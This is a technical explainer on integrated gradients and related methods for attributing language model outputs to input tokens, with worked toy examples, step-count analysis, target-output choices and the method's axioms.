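# Integrated gradients and sequential integrated gradients for attributing language model predictions to input tokens

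## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to tokens, and why is the gradient alone not enough?

Attribution methods divide responsibility for one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a number. Software usually displays these numbers as highlighting of varying strength. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that computes the numbers from the model's gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input changes. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) adapted the method to text by changing one word at a time while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed.

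Enguehard compared the two methods on film-review sentences, including "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest." Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts such sentences into positive and negative, gives this one a 0.95 probability of being negative. Both methods ranked "junk" in the top fifth of the tokens. They disagreed about "greasiest", which the model receives as several tokens. Integrated gradients gave a high score to "gr", while the sequential variant gave one to "ea".

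When we give "junk" a high score, we claim that the classifier's output owes more to that token than to most of the others. The claim is about the model, not about whether the review is actually hostile. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to classify questions by the type of answer they call for. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, they found that "charles" had a high score as a sign that the answer should be yes or no. The name doesn't indicate that in English, so the score was useful because it showed that the model had learned a spurious association.

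A list of scores also doesn't show how the tokens worked together. A single score for "junk" in the fixed phrase "junk food" cannot show whether the classifier responded to the word alone or to the pair. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged at the end of their paper that they had not addressed the interactions between input features or the logic the network uses.

### Tokens, embeddings and the number to explain

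Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model represents each input token by an embedding, a vector that is often several hundred numbers long. With m tokens and n numbers per embedding, the input is a table of m × n numbers. We write x_ij for the j-th number in the embedding of the i-th token, and F for the function that turns the table into a single number.

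That single number is the target output, and the user has to choose it. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The target can be either the logit or the probability of a class. For a model that generates text, it is usually the logit or log-probability of one particular next token.

The scores depend on whether we explain the model's output probability or the logit, the number computed just before it. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) gives an example in which two inputs are added and the sum passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0.5. Setting the first input to 100 raises the output to practically 1, so that input gets a score of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still practically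 1, so each gets only 0.25. If we explain the sum (the logit) instead, each input of 100 gets a score of 100 in both cases. The paper therefore recommends explaining the logit. When a model has several classes, however, a token that raises every logit equally gets a positive score for each one, even though it doesn't change any probability.

### Gradient times input

The gradient of F consists of its partial derivatives ∂F/∂x_ij, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when x_ij changes slightly and all the other numbers stay fixed. One backward pass computes all of these derivatives, however long the text is. Tokens have no such derivatives because they cannot change gradually, as no word lies halfway between "junk" and "fine". Gradient methods therefore operate on embeddings, whose numbers can change by any amount.

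A rate is not yet a share of the output. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, people who want to know what a feature added multiply its weight by its value. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of the weight in a deep network, which gives the simplest gradient-based token score, gradient times input:

score of token i = Σ_j x_ij · ∂F/∂x_ij

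The sum over j adds the contributions of all the embedding's coordinates into one score for the token. A positive score means that the token raised the target output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Gradient times input is also the drop in output along the tangent to F at the actual input, followed back to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore describe it as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation is exact for a linear function but can be badly wrong for a deep network.

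"Setting the input to zero" introduces a comparison that the formula does not show. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that some such comparison is unavoidable, because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. They make the comparison explicit by defining an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for absence. For an image, the baseline might be a black image. For text, they use embeddings filled with zeros, while Enguehard prefers the embedding of a "mask" token, which replaces hidden words in the training of several language models.

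A token's score depends on what counts as its absence. Deleting "junk" compares the review with "this is food cinema at its greasiest", while replacing "junk" with a neutral word compares the review with a different sentence and may well change the word's score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that the user start by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They also point out that gradient times input implicitly uses an all-zeros baseline, whether or not the user had one in mind.

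### Saturation

The tangent is a poor guide wherever the function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function f therefore equals x below x = 1, where its slope is 1. From x = 1 onwards the ReLU is 0, so f stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible for the whole rise because it is the only variable. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. This flatness around the input is called saturation. It makes gradient times input violate a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. Under this condition, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature should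 get a nonzero score.

The gradient can also overstate an input's contribution. In a 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a single ReLU whose output stays at 0 until its input x passes 10. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 but the slope is 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1, about a hundred times the output. At x = 9.9, the score is 0.

Saturation at the output of a sentiment classifier is easy to correct. Suppose the classifier passes one logit through a sigmoid to get a probability p. The gradient of p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so the scores shrink as the prediction becomes more confident. Every token's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, and explaining the logit instead of p removes the effect. Saturation inside the network is harder to correct because it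 can reduce one token's score to near zero without affecting the score of the token next to it.

Shrikumar and colleagues report a case of this uneven kind from genetics, where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and then scored each position. Gradient times input missed GATA, although the task cannot be solved without it. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input. This single example, from the inventors of a competing method, shows that the failure can happen in a trained network but is little evidence of how often it does.

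### Removing words and running the model again

A more direct approach is to take a token away and see what happens. The leave-one-out score of a token is the change in the target output when the token gives way to its baseline:

leave-one-out score of token i = F(x) − F(x with token i at its baseline)

This correctly gives f(2) − f(0) = 1 for the saturated function above, but it requires one extra run of the model per token.

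Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to sentiment models by erasing a word and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. In "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a favourable review, "skip" scored −0.83. The network had apparently responded to the word's usual tone rather than its role in that sentence.

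Scores like this one make sense to a human reader, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against taking that as evidence that they are right. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one.

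Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they can recognize errors from the highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting is unfaithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful on every input, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

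Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself, usually with a deletion test, which ranks the tokens by score, removes or masks some of them, and records how the output changes. Four measures recur in the literature. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, defines three of them, and *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) gives the version of log-odds used here.

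- Comprehensiveness is the probability of the predicted class on the full text minus its probability once the top-ranked tokens are gone; high is good.
- Sufficiency is the probability on the full text minus the probability when only the top-ranked tokens remain; low is good.
- Log-odds is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability after masking the top-ranked tokens and the probability before; low, which in practice means strongly negative, is good.
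- AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages comprehensiveness or sufficiency over several cut-offs, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens; high is good for comprehensiveness and low for sufficiency.

In the junk-food review example, the model's prediction has a probability of 0.95. If masking the top two tokens lowers this to 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and the log-odds score for this sentence is ln(0.60/0.95), or about −0.46. If those two tokens alone produce a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. These are good scores for an explanation, to the extent that we can trust the model's behaviour on a sentence with missing tokens.

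By this standard, plain gradients contain some information, but not much. DeYoung and colleagues scored tokens by gradient, at random, and by LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. On film reviews, comprehensiveness averaged over the cut-offs was 0.142 for gradients, 0.058 for random scores and 0.187 for LIME. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts, it was 0.059 for gradients, 0.034 for random scores and 0.212 for LIME. The measure somewhat favours LIME, which also works by altering the text, but that does not explain why gradients did so little better than chance on FEVER.

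The same experiment shows that a more plausible attribution can be less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues also tested scores taken from attention, the weights with which a network combines its internal representations of the tokens. On the film reviews, these agreed better than LIME's scores with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they did worse on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187). Someone judging the two methods by eye would therefore probably have chosen the less faithful one.

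### Two words, two toy models

Leave-one-out also fails in some cases, as two small functions show. Let x1 and x2 stand for two words, each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.

The product model is x1 · x2. Its output is 1 only when both words are present, as in a detector for the phrase "not bad". The DNA task above has the same form, with two patterns instead of two words.

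The capped-sum model, min(1, x1 + x2), applies the earlier saturating function to the sum of the two words. One word is enough to reach the cap, and the second adds nothing. For example, another of Enguehard's reviews begins "a hideous, confusing spectacle", and either adjective might be enough for a classifier that detects hostility.

Suppose both words are present, and the baseline has both absent. Each model's output rises from 0 to 1, so the two words' scores should sum to 1. In the product model, removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1. In the capped-sum model, removing either word leaves the output at 1, so each word gets a score of 0.

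| Model | Output with both words absent | Output with both words present | Leave-one-out scores | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, x1 · x2 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Capped sum, min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Leave-one-out scores correctly describe what happens when a single word is removed: both words are necessary in the product model, and neither is in the capped-sum model. But the scores don't correctly divide responsibility for the prediction, because they add up to 2 in the first model and 0 in the second, when they should add up to 1. The total of 0 suggests that nothing made the review negative, when in fact two adjectives did. Giving each word one half in both models fixes the totals, but it doesn't distinguish a model that needs both words from one that needs only one of them.

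Gradient times input does no better than leave-one-out. The slope of x1 · x2 with respect to one word is the value of the other, which is 1, so each word scores 1. The capped sum rises only while x1 + x2 is below 1 and is flat after that. Its gradient at the input is therefore zero, and removing one word only brings the sum back to 1, where the output is still at its ceiling. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with the same behaviour to criticise both gradients and word removal. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the whole line from the baseline to the input, including the stretch where the output is still rising.

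## How are integrated gradients computed for a piece of text?

Integrated gradients works with the average of the gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, where gradient times input works with a single gradient at the end of it. Let x be the table of embedding numbers for the real text and x′ a table of the same size for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of the embedding number x_ij as

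IG_ij = (x_ij − x′_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_ij dα

The factor in front, x_ij − x′_ij, is the difference between this number's real value and its baseline value. Inside the integral, x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line between the two tables. At α = 0 it is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the real text. All the tokens move together, so at α = 0.5 every number in every embedding is halfway between its baseline and real values. The partial derivative is the slope of the output with respect to x_ij at a given point on the line. Integrating it over α from 0 to 1 gives the average slope along the line.

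The score is therefore the distance times the average slope. The scores in the whole table sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which the next section proves.

### Three small functions by hand

The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the points on the line between them are 2α, for α from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output, whereas gradient times input gave 0.

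The method also corrects scores that are too large. For the ReLU that stays at 0 until its input passes 10, gradient times input gave a score of 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output was 0.1. On the line from 0 to 10.1, the slope is 1 only between 10 and 10.1, so the average slope is 0.1/10.1. Multiplying this by the input of 10.1 gives a score of 0.1.

In the product model, x1 · x2, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The slope with respect to x1 is x2, which equals α on this line and averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. Each input changes by 1, so each word scores 1/2. In the capped-sum model, min(1, x1 + x2), the sum at each point is 2α. The slope is 1 until α = 1/2 and 0 after that, which also averages 1/2, so each word again scores 1/2.

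Both pairs of scores now add up to 1, as they should. In the product model, the slope climbs steadily from 0 to 1, while in the capped-sum model it starts at 1 and drops to 0 halfway. Both slopes average 0.5, so the two models get the same scores.

### From a sentence to token scores

Nobody can work out the average slope by hand for a real language model, so software estimates it by averaging the gradients at m points along the line.

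1. Split the text into tokens and look up their embeddings.
2. Choose a baseline embedding for each token, and choose the target output.
3. For each k from 1 to m, build the intermediate table x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), run the model on it, and compute the gradient of the target with a backward pass.
4. Average the m gradients, separately for each number in the table.
5. Multiply each average by x_ij − x′_ij.
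6. Add up the results over the coordinates of each token's embedding to get one score per token.
7. Check that the token scores add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′).

In one line, steps 3 to 6 are

score of token i ≈ Σ_j (x_ij − x′_ij) × (1/m) Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_ij

*Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial from the software company Seldon, applies integrated gradients to DistilBERT, a small language model further trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The model classifies one test sentence, "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", as negative. The target is the probability of the predicted class. The baseline replaces each ordinary token with the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. (A later section discusses what should stand for an absent token.) The markers for the start and end of the text are the same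 in the baseline and the input, so they score exactly 0. Each embedding has 768 coordinates, and summing the attributions over them gives one score per token. "Dislike" has a positive score because it pushed the prediction towards negative sentiment, and "love" has a negative score.

The plain sum in step 6 is one way to combine the coordinate scores. It keeps their signs and preserves completeness, but large positive and negative scores can cancel, so a token with coordinate scores of +0.3 and −0.3 gets a total of 0. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks tokens by the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate scores, which is about 0.42 for the same token. This score is never negative, so it loses the sign that separates "love" from "dislike", and the token scores no longer add up to the change in output. *XU-RS* therefore uses it only for ranking and runs its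 numerical check on the signed sum.

In the earliest use of integrated gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues looked for new rules for classifying questions by answer type. Hand-written rules for this task look for trigger phrases, such as an opening "when" for a date. The researchers trained a convolutional network on WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about tables, and checked which words scored highly against a baseline of all-zero embeddings. This is the classifier that treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no answer. "How many" scored highly for numeric answers, which matched the existing rules. "Total number" also did, and they proposed it as a new rule. They judged the highlighting by eye on a handful of questions, which shows that the scores can suggest hypotheses about a model but doesn't measure how often those hypotheses are right.

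### How many steps are enough?

Averaging over m points only approximates the integral, and the toy models show how large the error can be. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal intervals and take the slope at the right-hand end of each. With 10 steps on the product model, the slopes are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, so they average 0.55 instead of 0.5. On the capped sum, the slope is 1 at only four of the ten points, because the fifth lies on the kink, where software normally sets the slope of a ReLU to 0.

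| Steps | Product model, each word | Product model, total | Capped sum, each word | Capped sum, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.502 | 1.003 | 0.497 | 0.993 |
| Exact | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals should be 1, so the completeness check reveals the error even when the right scores are unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5 per cent, and they advise developers to run the check and add steps if it fails. The product model comes within 5 per cent at 20 steps and the capped sum at 40.

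How quickly the error shrinks depends on how unevenly the slope changes along the line. For a smooth function sampled at the left-hand end of each interval, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error. With g(α) for the quantity to integrate and g′ for its rate of change, the bound is

error ≲ ½ Σ |g′(α_k)| × (width of interval k)²

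With m equal intervals, each width is 1/m, so doubling the number of steps halves the bound. For the product model, g(α) = α and g′ = 1, so the bound is 1/(2m), or 0.05 at 10 steps, which is also the size of the error in the table. The paper spaces the sample points unevenly to minimize the bound for a given number of steps.

Language models can have much less regular slopes. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′) for the base and large versions of two widely used text models, BERT and RoBERTa. They used 100 random texts from each of three classification datasets. For the large BERT on news articles, about 60 of the 100 texts came within 5 per cent by 100 steps, and 98 did by 1,000. Across all models and datasets, between 95 and 100 of the 100 texts came within 5 per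 cent by 1,000 steps.

A few texts had far larger gaps, some of more than 700 per cent even at 5,000 steps, and adding steps sometimes made the gap larger. Makino and colleagues trace this to gradients that are close to zero along most of the line and very large in one narrow stretch. In one text the gap was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, because the coarser grid missed a large gradient that the finer one sampled. The resulting errors were concentrated on particular tokens. Part of the 700 per cent may arise because the paper expresses the gap as a fraction of F(x) − F(x′), which makes the percentage very large when the two outputs are nearly equal.

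Their counts probably make convergence look somewhat easier than it is, since a text qualifies at the first number of steps that brings its gap within 5 per cent, and the gap can grow again afterwards. Still, it seems to be good practical advice to start with a modest number of steps, double it until the gap settles, and do this for each text separately. Researchers have usually used one fixed number for a whole experiment. According to Makino and colleagues' survey, Enguehard used 50 or 250 steps, and Sanyal and Ren used between 10 and 300.

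### What the completeness check misses

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the completeness check equals the numerical error of the integral. That gap measures only the error in the total, and errors in individual scores can cancel, as the toy models show. For example, a model could add together two product models and one capped-sum model, each with its own pair of words. When all six words are present, each should score 0.5, for a total of 3. With 10 steps, the four words in the products score 0.55 each and the two in the capped sum score 0.40 each. The total is still 4 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.40 = 3, so the scores pass the check exactly, even though each one is wrong and the product words rank above the capped-sum words when all six should tie.

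*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in trained image classifiers, approximate scores can be inaccurate even when they pass the completeness check. If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, the line from the baseline to the input can be divided into segments along which the gradient is constant, so the integral can be computed exactly, segment by segment. The paper compared these exact scores with approximate ones that used enough steps to pass the check. On three networks, the approximate scores were off by 24, 25 and 45 per cent on average. Getting within 5 per cent of the exact scores took about 137 to 269 steps, excluding images that needed more than 1,000.

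The same paper recommends the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each interval and needed about 92 to 223 steps. This rule is exact on the product model, because the slope there changes at a constant rate. But it can be less accurate than using the left-hand ends alone. On the capped sum with 10 steps, the trapezoidal rule gives 0.45, while the left-hand ends happen to give the correct 0.5. The exact method is of little use for current language models, because their attention layers are not made of linear pieces, so there is usually no exact answer to compare with.

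Token rankings can also be stable when the scores fail the check. Achara and colleagues used expected gradients, a variant that draws baselines and points on the line at random, to explain a measure of uncertainty between 0 and 1 in a language model with 3 billion parameters. On four artificial medical questions, drawing more samples left the ranking of the tokens almost unchanged, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the sum of the scores missed the change in output by a median of 0.065, against a tolerance of 0.01. With an all-zero baseline, the correlation was 0.984 and the error was 0.643. The ranking may be good enough for someone who only wants the top few tokens, but the individual scores meant little. When they switched to ordinary integrated gradients with more points and used a matching question as the baseline, the error fell to at most about 0.00001.

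Even that tiny gap did not prove that the scores measured the intended effect. The baseline in these cases was the same question without a decisive test result, trimmed or padded to fit the token positions of the original. In one case, adding the test result to the normally processed question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. Measured against the trimmed baseline, however, uncertainty rose by 0.003, and the scores added up to 0.003. It is therefore worth running the model on the baseline before and after trimming or padding it.

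### Logit, probability or log-probability

The choice of target output matters more for integrated gradients than for a single gradient. For a classifier with one logit and probability p, the gradient of p is the logit's gradient times p(1 − p), and the gradient of ln p is the logit's gradient times 1 − p. At a single point, neither factor changes the ranking of tokens. But p changes along the line from the baseline to the input, so the factors give some parts of the line more weight than others.

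Suppose p is 0.5 at the baseline. On the early part of the line, only token A affects the logit, and it raises p to 0.9. On the rest of the line, only token B affects the logit, and it raises p to 0.99.

| Target | Score of A | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.197 | 2.398 | 4.595 |
| Probability | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Log-probability | 0.588 | 0.095 | 0.683 |

B scores slightly higher if we explain the logit, but much lower if we explain either of the other quantities. All the rows are correct. B raised the logit more, but by then the probability could rise only a little further.

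With several classes, there is also the problem of tokens that raise every logit equally. The softmax, the function that turns logits z_1, …, z_n into probabilities, gives class c the probability

y_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_i e^(z_i)

Adding the same amount t to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because a factor e^t appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that t may depend on the input. Two classifiers could then give identical probabilities for every text even though, in one of them, the word "the" raises all the logits by 5. Attributions based on logits would make "the" look very important in that classifier but not in the other. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such a change to an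 image classifier. Heatmaps based on logits became badly distorted, while those based on probabilities stayed the same.

The usual reason to avoid probabilities is that their gradients vanish when the model is confident. Lerma and Lucas argue that this reason is weak for integrated gradients, since the line normally includes points where the model is not yet confident, and they recommend using probabilities. However, in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the methods that integrate gradients did better with logits when tested on image models with planted triggers, where the part of the image responsible for the output is known. Lerma and Lucas show what can happen to logits in principle, but not how large the common shift is in models that people train, and neither result comes from text.

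Log-probability looks like a reasonable compromise for language models. Its gradient is

∂ ln y_c/∂x = ∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i y_i · ∂z_i/∂x

so a shift common to all logits drops out, as it does when the target is the difference between two logits, a contrastive target that a later section takes up. The gradient also does not vanish when the chosen token is unlikely, though it still does when the token is nearly certain. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities with two related methods on images and mostly saw no noticeable difference from probabilities, but they call these tests preliminary.

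### Generated text, one output token at a time

A generated answer is a sequence of tokens, each with its own probability, so it has no single target output. The common solution is to explain the output tokens one by one. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017 with an English-German translation system built on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token after another. They attributed the probability of each German token to the English tokens, using a baseline that set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. In the translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the attribution for "Morgen" went to "morning", and most of that for "und" went to "and". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps and thought this was because the network was highly nonlinear. The alignments are plausible, but Sundararajan and colleagues did not report testing whether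 the system relied on those words.

Current language models produce each token from the prompt and the tokens they have already written. To explain the third token of an answer, we give the model the prompt and the first two tokens, and take the log-probability of the third as the target. We can interpolate the embeddings of the first two answer tokens between the baseline and their actual values, as we do for the prompt, so that they also receive scores. Alternatively, we can hold them fixed so that only the prompt tokens receive scores.

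In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) applied integrated gradients in this way to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They computed the score of every input token for every answer token, took absolute values, and added them up, first over the answer and then over the pieces of each word. Taking absolute values keeps a word's scores from cancelling out when the word raises the model's output for one answer token and lowers it for another, but it also means that the final scores do not add up to any change in output. They then gave the model the five highest-scoring words and prompted it to revise its explanation of the answer.

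They also tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The gap in the completeness check levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen's gap levelled off more slowly and erratically, so they used 1,000 steps for it. These results are averages over texts, so given Makino and colleagues' results, some individual texts probably needed more steps.

One run of integrated gradients takes m forward and m backward passes, plus two forward passes for the check, regardless of input length. A backward pass takes very roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so 50 steps take about as much as 150 forward passes. Leave-one-out needs only 21 forward passes for a 20-token sentence, so it takes less compute for short texts. For a 2,000-token prompt it needs 2,001, somewhat more than the equivalent of about 1,500 forward passes that integrated gradients needs at 500 steps. The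 steps are independent, so software can process several at once if memory allows.

Explaining the output token by token multiplies this computation by the number of output tokens. At 500 steps per token, a 20-token answer takes 10,000 forward and backward passes. If only the signed totals over the answer are needed, a single 500-step run with the whole answer's log-probability as the target gives the same totals as 20 separate runs, as long as the earlier answer tokens stay fixed. This works because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. Wang and Atanasova could not have used this shortcut because they drop the signs before adding.

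## What do the axioms guarantee, and do they single out this method?

If masking the top-ranked tokens barely changes a model's output, the attribution scores may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the masked text may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated these explanations. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any sensible attribution should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them. They argued that integrated gradients does and that, under certain further conditions, no other method does. Integrated gradients does satisfy the axioms, apart from some technical exceptions, but the uniqueness claims were wrong as stated, and later papers repaired them by adding conditions.

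### What each axiom rules out

Sensitivity (a) requires a nonzero score for a feature that changes the output on its own. Gradient times input violates this axiom on the saturated function. Sensitivity (b) requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores. Of the axioms in this section, only sensitivity (b) rules out dividing the change in output equally among all the tokens, which would be useless because "junk" and "at" would always get the same score.

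Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). The scores are therefore in the same units as the target output, so a token with a score of 0.3 accounts for a change of 0.3 in that output. Leave-one-out violates completeness in both toy models. Sundararajan and colleagues think the axiom matters most when people use the model's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium.

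We could rescale leave-one-out scores so that they add up to the change in output, but that would violate linearity. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of each model's scores. Suppose a model computes x1 · x2 + x3, where each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three words present, leave-one-out gives each word 1, but the output rises by 2, so rescaling gives each word 2/3. If we instead score x1 · x2 and x3 separately, rescaling gives words 1 and 2 a score of 1/2 each and word 3 a score of 1. Linearity requires the full model to have these same scores, but rescaling its scores directly shifts 1/3 from word 3 to words 1 and 2, which don't affect word 3's contribution.

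Symmetry applies to two features that can be swapped without changing the function's output. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. A method that switched on the words from left to right and credited each with the change it caused would break this rule. In the capped-sum model, it would give "hideous" 1 and "confusing" 0 only because "hideous" comes first.

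Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can produce different weights for the same function, for instance from different random starting values, and they see no reason for the explanations to differ.

### Two networks that compute the same function

DeepLIFT, the method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline, violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

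f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the ReLU on x1. If x1 is at least 1, the order makes no difference, and if x1 is less than 1, both outputs are 0. So f and g are the same function.

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1). On the line from the baseline (0, 0) to this input, their outputs stay at 0 for the first half and then have a slope of 1 in x1 and −1 in x2. Integrated gradients therefore gives x1 a score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x2 a score of 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5 in both networks.

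DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with what Shrikumar and colleagues call a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output since the baseline divided by the change in its input. In f, the input of the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 but its output rises only from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. This halves the contributions of x1 and x2 from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the input of the ReLU on x1 − 1 rises by 3 and its output by 2, so its multiplier of 2/3 reduces the contribution of x1 from 3 to 2. The last ReLU leaves the contributions unchanged, so the scores are 2 and −1.

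The first unit of increase in x1 has no effect on the output in either network. DeepLIFT attributes this loss to x1 alone in g but spreads it over both inputs in f, because the ReLU that causes it sits in a different place. Derivatives avoid this problem because, by the chain rule, they multiply to the same result whatever intermediate steps the network uses. Ratios of finite differences can depend on those steps once a neuron combines several inputs.

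Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method, passes the output value back through the network and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs, in proportion to their contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it also gives different scores for f and g. Whether it does depends on how it treats constants such as the −1. If only the inputs receive shares of the value, the scores are the same two pairs as DeepLIFT's. If the constant also receives a share, x1 scores 3 and x2 scores −1 in both networks. Gradient times input gives the same scores, and Shrikumar and colleagues consider the original rules of layer-wise relevance propagation equivalent to it up to a scaling factor.

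Two networks can compute the same function through different internal steps. A method that satisfies implementation invariance gives both networks the same attributions, so those attributions cannot show which steps a network uses to reach its answer.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from two facts of elementary calculus. Let φ(α) be the output at the point α on the line:

φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

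By the chain rule, the slope of φ is the sum of the slopes of F in each direction, each multiplied by the speed of movement in that direction:

φ′(α) = Σ_ij (x_ij − x′_ij) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_ij

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives Σ_ij IG_ij, the sum of all the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

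The 2017 paper states this result for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input, and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

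The condition on the path can fail in a simple network. The function max(x1, x2) has no partial derivatives where x1 = x2, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. If the software sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, the scores are (0, 1) for ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 and (1, 0) for ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. Both pairs add up to the correct total, but they violate symmetry and implementation invariance. Exact ties along a whole line should be rare with trained embeddings, so this is a minor problem for text.

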